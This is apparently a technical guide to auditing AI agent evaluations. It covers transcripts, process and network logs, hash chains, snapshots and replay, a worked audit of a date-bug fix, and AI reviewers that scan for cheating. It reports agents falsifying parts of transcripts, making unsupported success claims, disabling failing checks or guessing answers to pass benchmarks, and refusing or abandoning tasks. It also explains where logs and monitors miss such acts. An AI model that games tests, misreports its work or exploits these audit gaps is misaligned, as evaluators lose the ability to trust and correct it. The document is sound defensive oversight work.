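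Vague suspicions are hard to audit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that anyone checking a claim should specify four things before reading the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, "The agent didn't cheat" is too vague, but an evaluator with a record of file changes for the period can check the claim "The agent changed no file in `/app/tests` between the start of the trial and its final message."

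The auditor judges each claim about the session to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. One confirmed violation is enough to contradict a claim about all of an agent's actions. Supporting such a claim is harder, because the auditor also needs evidence that no action went unrecorded.

### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and the output the agent received | Effects that printed nothing, and anything the harness failed to save |
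| Command log | Each command, its time and its exit status | What a script did internally, and why the agent ran it |
| Operating-system events | Which processes ran, what started them and which files they opened | The agent's reasons, and effects on outside services |
| Network log | Which addresses the environment contacted, and when | Usually the content, because of encryption, and whether the other side acted on it |
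| Difference between starting and final state | Lasting changes in the places compared | The order of changes, who made them, and anything the agent created and then deleted |

A command that takes up one line in a transcript, such as `python build.py`, can start dozens of processes and write files in several folders. Operating-system events record those effects, but the agent's reason for running the script appears only in the transcript.

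Zheng and colleagues measured how much the other records add by comparing a system that uses evidence from the host machine with an AI reviewer that saw only the task, the transcript and the result. Across 144 runs, some honest and some repeating known exploits, the host-based system reached a verdict in 126 and was right in 96% of those. If its 18 abstentions count as errors, it was right in 84% of all runs. The transcript-only reviewer was right 36% of the time. The runs came from tasks where inspecting the task files could not settle whether the agent had cheated, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

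Tracing tools can record operating-system events without changes to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to capture the agent's traffic with the model and link it to what the machine then does. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that this approach can fail to link delayed effects to the agent. For example, an agent may add an entry to the system's scheduler and exit. If the scheduler starts the process long afterwards, nothing in that event connects it to the agent. *AgentLoupe* therefore generates identifiers inside the kernel that follow the effects of each exchange with the model. An auditor without such a tool can at least compare the scheduler's entries before and after the trial.

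### Records the agent cannot change

An agent that can write to its own log can also alter it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records that harnesses save with a separate record of the same runs. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5 had gaps, and nothing in the saved files revealed them. Across five harnesses, though, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

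Developers often protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. A hash chain doesn't protect against entries that were false when the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed as valid in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a more elaborate logging system that protects recorded events but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

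Zhao proves that this limit applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Suppose an agent sends three emails but logs only two. Its signed log is identical to that of an agent that sent just those two. An auditor who has only this log can't tell the two cases apart by any rule, so the log can't support a claim that every email had approval.

A hash chain also fails if someone with enough access rewrites all of it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that lets operators copy the latest hash to external append-only storage. A rewritten chain would no longer match the stored hash.

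Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether someone had altered them. They had first checked that a strong model could not tell the altered version from the original when it saw the two side by side.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
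| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

A separate log kept by the sandbox worked much better. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes that ran. A program then compared this log with the harness's record, treating entries found only in the sandbox's log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as fabrications. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. Giving AI readers the sandbox's log hardly changed how often they identified what had gone wrong in a run, so a program should do the comparison.

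An evaluator should keep at least one log outside the agent's container, under an account the agent can't use, and record events there as they occur. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so evaluators usually have to add one.

### How the environment changes the audit

Suppose the fourteenth action in a trial is `python clean.py data.csv`. If calls are stateless, an auditor can restore both files as they were before that action and rerun only that command. This often reproduces the result, provided the package versions match and the script doesn't depend on the clock, the network or a background process.

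In a persistent session, an action's effect can depend on the actions before it. For example, the effect of `rows = rows[100:]` depends on what `rows` already contained. To determine what the action did, an auditor needs either a snapshot from just before it or a replay of the session from the start.

The snapshot has to include memory as well as files. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving agents' state, creates a restore point by combining a checkpoint of the running processes with a snapshot of the filesystem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that such a restore point doesn't cover outside services. Replaying a session may send an email a second time, so the auditor should disconnect the restored copy from real services.

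Frequent snapshots take little time compared with replay. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about 1.1 seconds to save a self-hosted E2B virtual machine and 0.8 seconds for another product. Copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions instead took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it spent repeating the actions. At 1.1 seconds each, snapshots after every action would add about a minute to a 60-action trial. An evaluator who wants to save storage could take a snapshot every ten actions and replay the few in between.

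Closing an ephemeral environment destroys the evidence of what the agent did, often before anyone reads the score. The harness should automatically export the files and a record of the processes, including after crashes and timeouts, because those trials are especially likely to need an audit. The export should happen before grading starts so that it doesn't mix the grader's changes with the agent's.

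### What a replay can establish

An exact replay of an agent's decisions, unlike a rerun of its commands, has to reuse the model's recorded replies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a model on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the server handles at the same time.

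| What the auditor wants to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Did this command produce this output? | Restore the state and run the command without the model |
| Did the harness handle the replies correctly? | Run the harness again with recorded model and tool replies |
| Would the agent do the same thing again? | Start the agent several times from the same state |

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that offers the second method and treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that if the agent may make calls that match nothing in the recording, the replay needs a rule for handling them as well as a fixed list of tool replies.

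*Causal Agent Replay* reports how often replayed actions match the originals, instead of assuming they will. The auditor should also note where the first mismatch occurs, because later actions in the replay may be responses to a different situation.

Auditors can also make their own conclusions easier to repeat. Zheng and colleagues' system uses fixed rules rather than a model to derive part of the verdict from the saved evidence. Anyone who applies these rules to the same evidence gets the same result in less than two minutes.

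### The audit, step by step

1. Fix the question. Write down the claims to check, the period they cover and the records that would settle each one.
2. Preserve the records. Export the logs and the final state, compute checksums and work only on copies. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends saving the prompts, replies and plans, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the configuration files and tools that the agent actually used.
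3. Rebuild a timeline. Merge the records by time, after correcting for differences between clocks. Include changes that were still pending at the end, which an open-effects record would list.
4. Match each claim to a tool output, and each output to the final state. Check that the output concerns the right version of the right thing. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the version before its fix.
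5. List the changes that no recorded action explains. These may come from a script, a background process, another user or a gap in the transcript.
6. Replay the doubtful steps, changing one condition at a time.
7. Grade the confidence of each finding. Confidence is high when a replay or two separately written records confirm a finding, and low when it rests only on the agent's own words. If the deciding record is missing, the finding is undecidable, and the auditor should name that record.

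The fourth step benefits from a fresh reader. In *RUIBench*, a new model that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's as false. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again.

### An example audit

An agent has to fix a date bug in `report.py` so that 12 tests pass, without changing the tests. It works in a persistent shell inside a container set to New York time. The host machine logs processes and network connections, and the harness saves the files and memory when the session ends. The agent's last message is "Fixed the date bug. All tests passed." The grader then copies the project into a fresh container with the same time setting, and one test fails.

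| Time | Event | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Tests run, 10 pass and 2 fail | Transcript, process log |
| 10:04 | Agent runs `export TZ=UTC` | Transcript only |
| 10:05 | `pip install tzdata` runs | Process log, network log |
| 10:06 | Agent edits `report.py` | Transcript |
| 10:07 | Tests run, 12 pass | Transcript, process log |
| 10:09 | Agent edits `report.py` again to tidy it | Transcript |
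| 10:10 | Agent reports success | Transcript |
| 10:12 | Grader runs the tests, 11 pass and 1 fails | Grader's log |

The `export` command is missing from the process log because the shell runs it without starting a process. The installation is missing from the transcript.

The results may differ because the second edit broke something, because the tests depend on the time zone variable, or because they need the extra package. The auditor restores the saved session on an isolated machine, recovers the 10:07 version of `report.py` from the recorded edits, and runs the original tests four times.

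| Replay | `report.py` | `TZ` | `tzdata` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:07 version | UTC | Installed | 12 pass |
| 2 | Final version | UTC | Installed | 12 pass |
| 3 | Final version | Not set | Installed | 11 pass, 1 fails |
| 4 | Final version | UTC | Removed | 12 pass |

Only the time zone variable makes a difference. The edit fixed one of the two original failures, and the variable hid the other. The variable was set only in the agent's shell, so it was absent when the grader ran the tests.

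| Claim | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tests passed at 10:07 | Supported | High, because the process log and a replay agree with the transcript |
| The date bug is fixed | Contradicted | High, because the grader's run and replay 3 fail on the same test |
| The agent never changed the test files | Undecidable | Their checksums match at the start and end, but a log of file changes would be needed to rule out an edit that the agent later reversed |
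| A process in the agent's session installed a package | Supported | High, because two logs outside the container record it |

Nothing here suggests the agent meant to deceive anyone. Its test result was accurate for its session, but it didn't mention that the result depended on a variable it had set. The package didn't affect the score, but its presence is still unexplained. The process log shows that the agent's shell started the installation, so the harness may have failed to save a tool call, as has happened with SWE-agent.

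With stateless calls, the variable would have disappeared before the 10:07 test. The agent would have seen the remaining failure itself and had a chance to fix it.

### Searching many transcripts

Few evaluators can audit every trial in this detail, so most search the transcripts for patterns and examine the suspicious transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program or AI prompt that looks for one kind of event.

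After a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes refused to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they built an AI scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labeled transcripts, the scanner separated refusals from other runs almost perfectly. This close agreement did not mean the labels were complete, because the check also turned up agents that had given up and called the task unsolvable. The researchers changed their definition of refusal to include them.

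The procedure allows reading only the start and end of some transcripts, to cover more of them, but this can miss cheating in the middle of a run. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how much searching logs can change a benchmark's results. They examined runs by 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. For instance, some expected answers broke the airline's policy, and some database entries were wrong. Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

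Their scanner was run only on failed runs, so it could find errors that lower scores but not ones that raise them, such as the airline tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. An evaluator has to check successful runs too.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to look at behaviour that the score leaves out. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often.

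### AI reviewers and their errors

CAISI uses AI reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its first reviewers were deliberately oversensitive, flagging every internet search or every solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers return message numbers so that a person can find the relevant passage quickly, and CAISI stores the human labels to test later versions of the reviewers.

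Reviewers made fewer mistakes when they had more information. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result. It also gave them the known solution, which reduced false alarms, particularly on hacking challenges where the secret string can be hidden in many places. Clearer task rules helped too. CAISI combines the judgements of several models because each makes occasional mistakes, and it uses their disagreements to find unclear instructions.

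People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, though its reviewers may have missed others. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that did not fix the real problem, such as disabling the failing check. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded.

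Published error rates vary widely with the task. In the table, precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the reviewer flags.

| Reviewer | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Flawed benchmark tasks | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Flawed benchmark tasks | 73% | 96% |
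| GPT-6 Astra with a one-line request, tested by Yang and colleagues | Unsupported claims in reports | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra with detailed guidance, tested by Yang and colleagues | Unsupported claims in reports | 91% | 87% |

The last two rows show results for the same model on the same reports. With guidance on which kinds of false claim to look for and how to compare each claim with the record, the model missed 13% of the unsupported claims, compared with 40% without it.

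Long sessions are harder to review. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can recognise cheating, the best judges exceeded 93% accuracy overall. The four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two sources that most resemble agent evaluations, both of which contain long records of tool use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that surface features can also mislead judges, which treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

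Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Judged against the human review, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 airline tasks and Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9. The published counts imply that both models wrongly flagged six or seven of the same tasks, so requiring them to agree would have kept most of Sonnet's false alarms. The human labels are also open to dispute, since a second human team disagreed with the first on 9 of the 50 tasks.

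Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts involve cheating, and an automated reviewer catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags about 59 transcripts, of which only 9 or 10 involve cheating. People can manage to read 59 transcripts, but reporting them all as cheating would overstate the amount of cheating about sixfold. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to find out what the reviewer misses.

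### Publishing transcripts

Evaluators who keep their transcripts can check them again when someone finds a new problem. The SWE-bench team publishes the logs and transcripts for its leaderboard entries. CAISI reports that after the git-history loophole was discovered, users searched these files to see how far it had affected past results. With only the scores, they would have had to rerun every agent, and some models might no longer have been available.

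Published transcripts can also reveal differences in how evaluators set up a benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run it without access. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which was correct.

Publishing transcripts can expose solutions to future models, and the transcripts may contain passwords or personal data. CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset, or at least describing the configuration and the review method. *Chronicle* (2026), which records agent runs for testing, removes sensitive values before saving anything and keeps the structure around them.

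Removing data once it has been logged is harder, because deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing its hashes from the decisions made and fingerprints of the content, and storing the encrypted content separately. If an operator erases the content, an auditor can still verify which decisions the log recorded and in what order.
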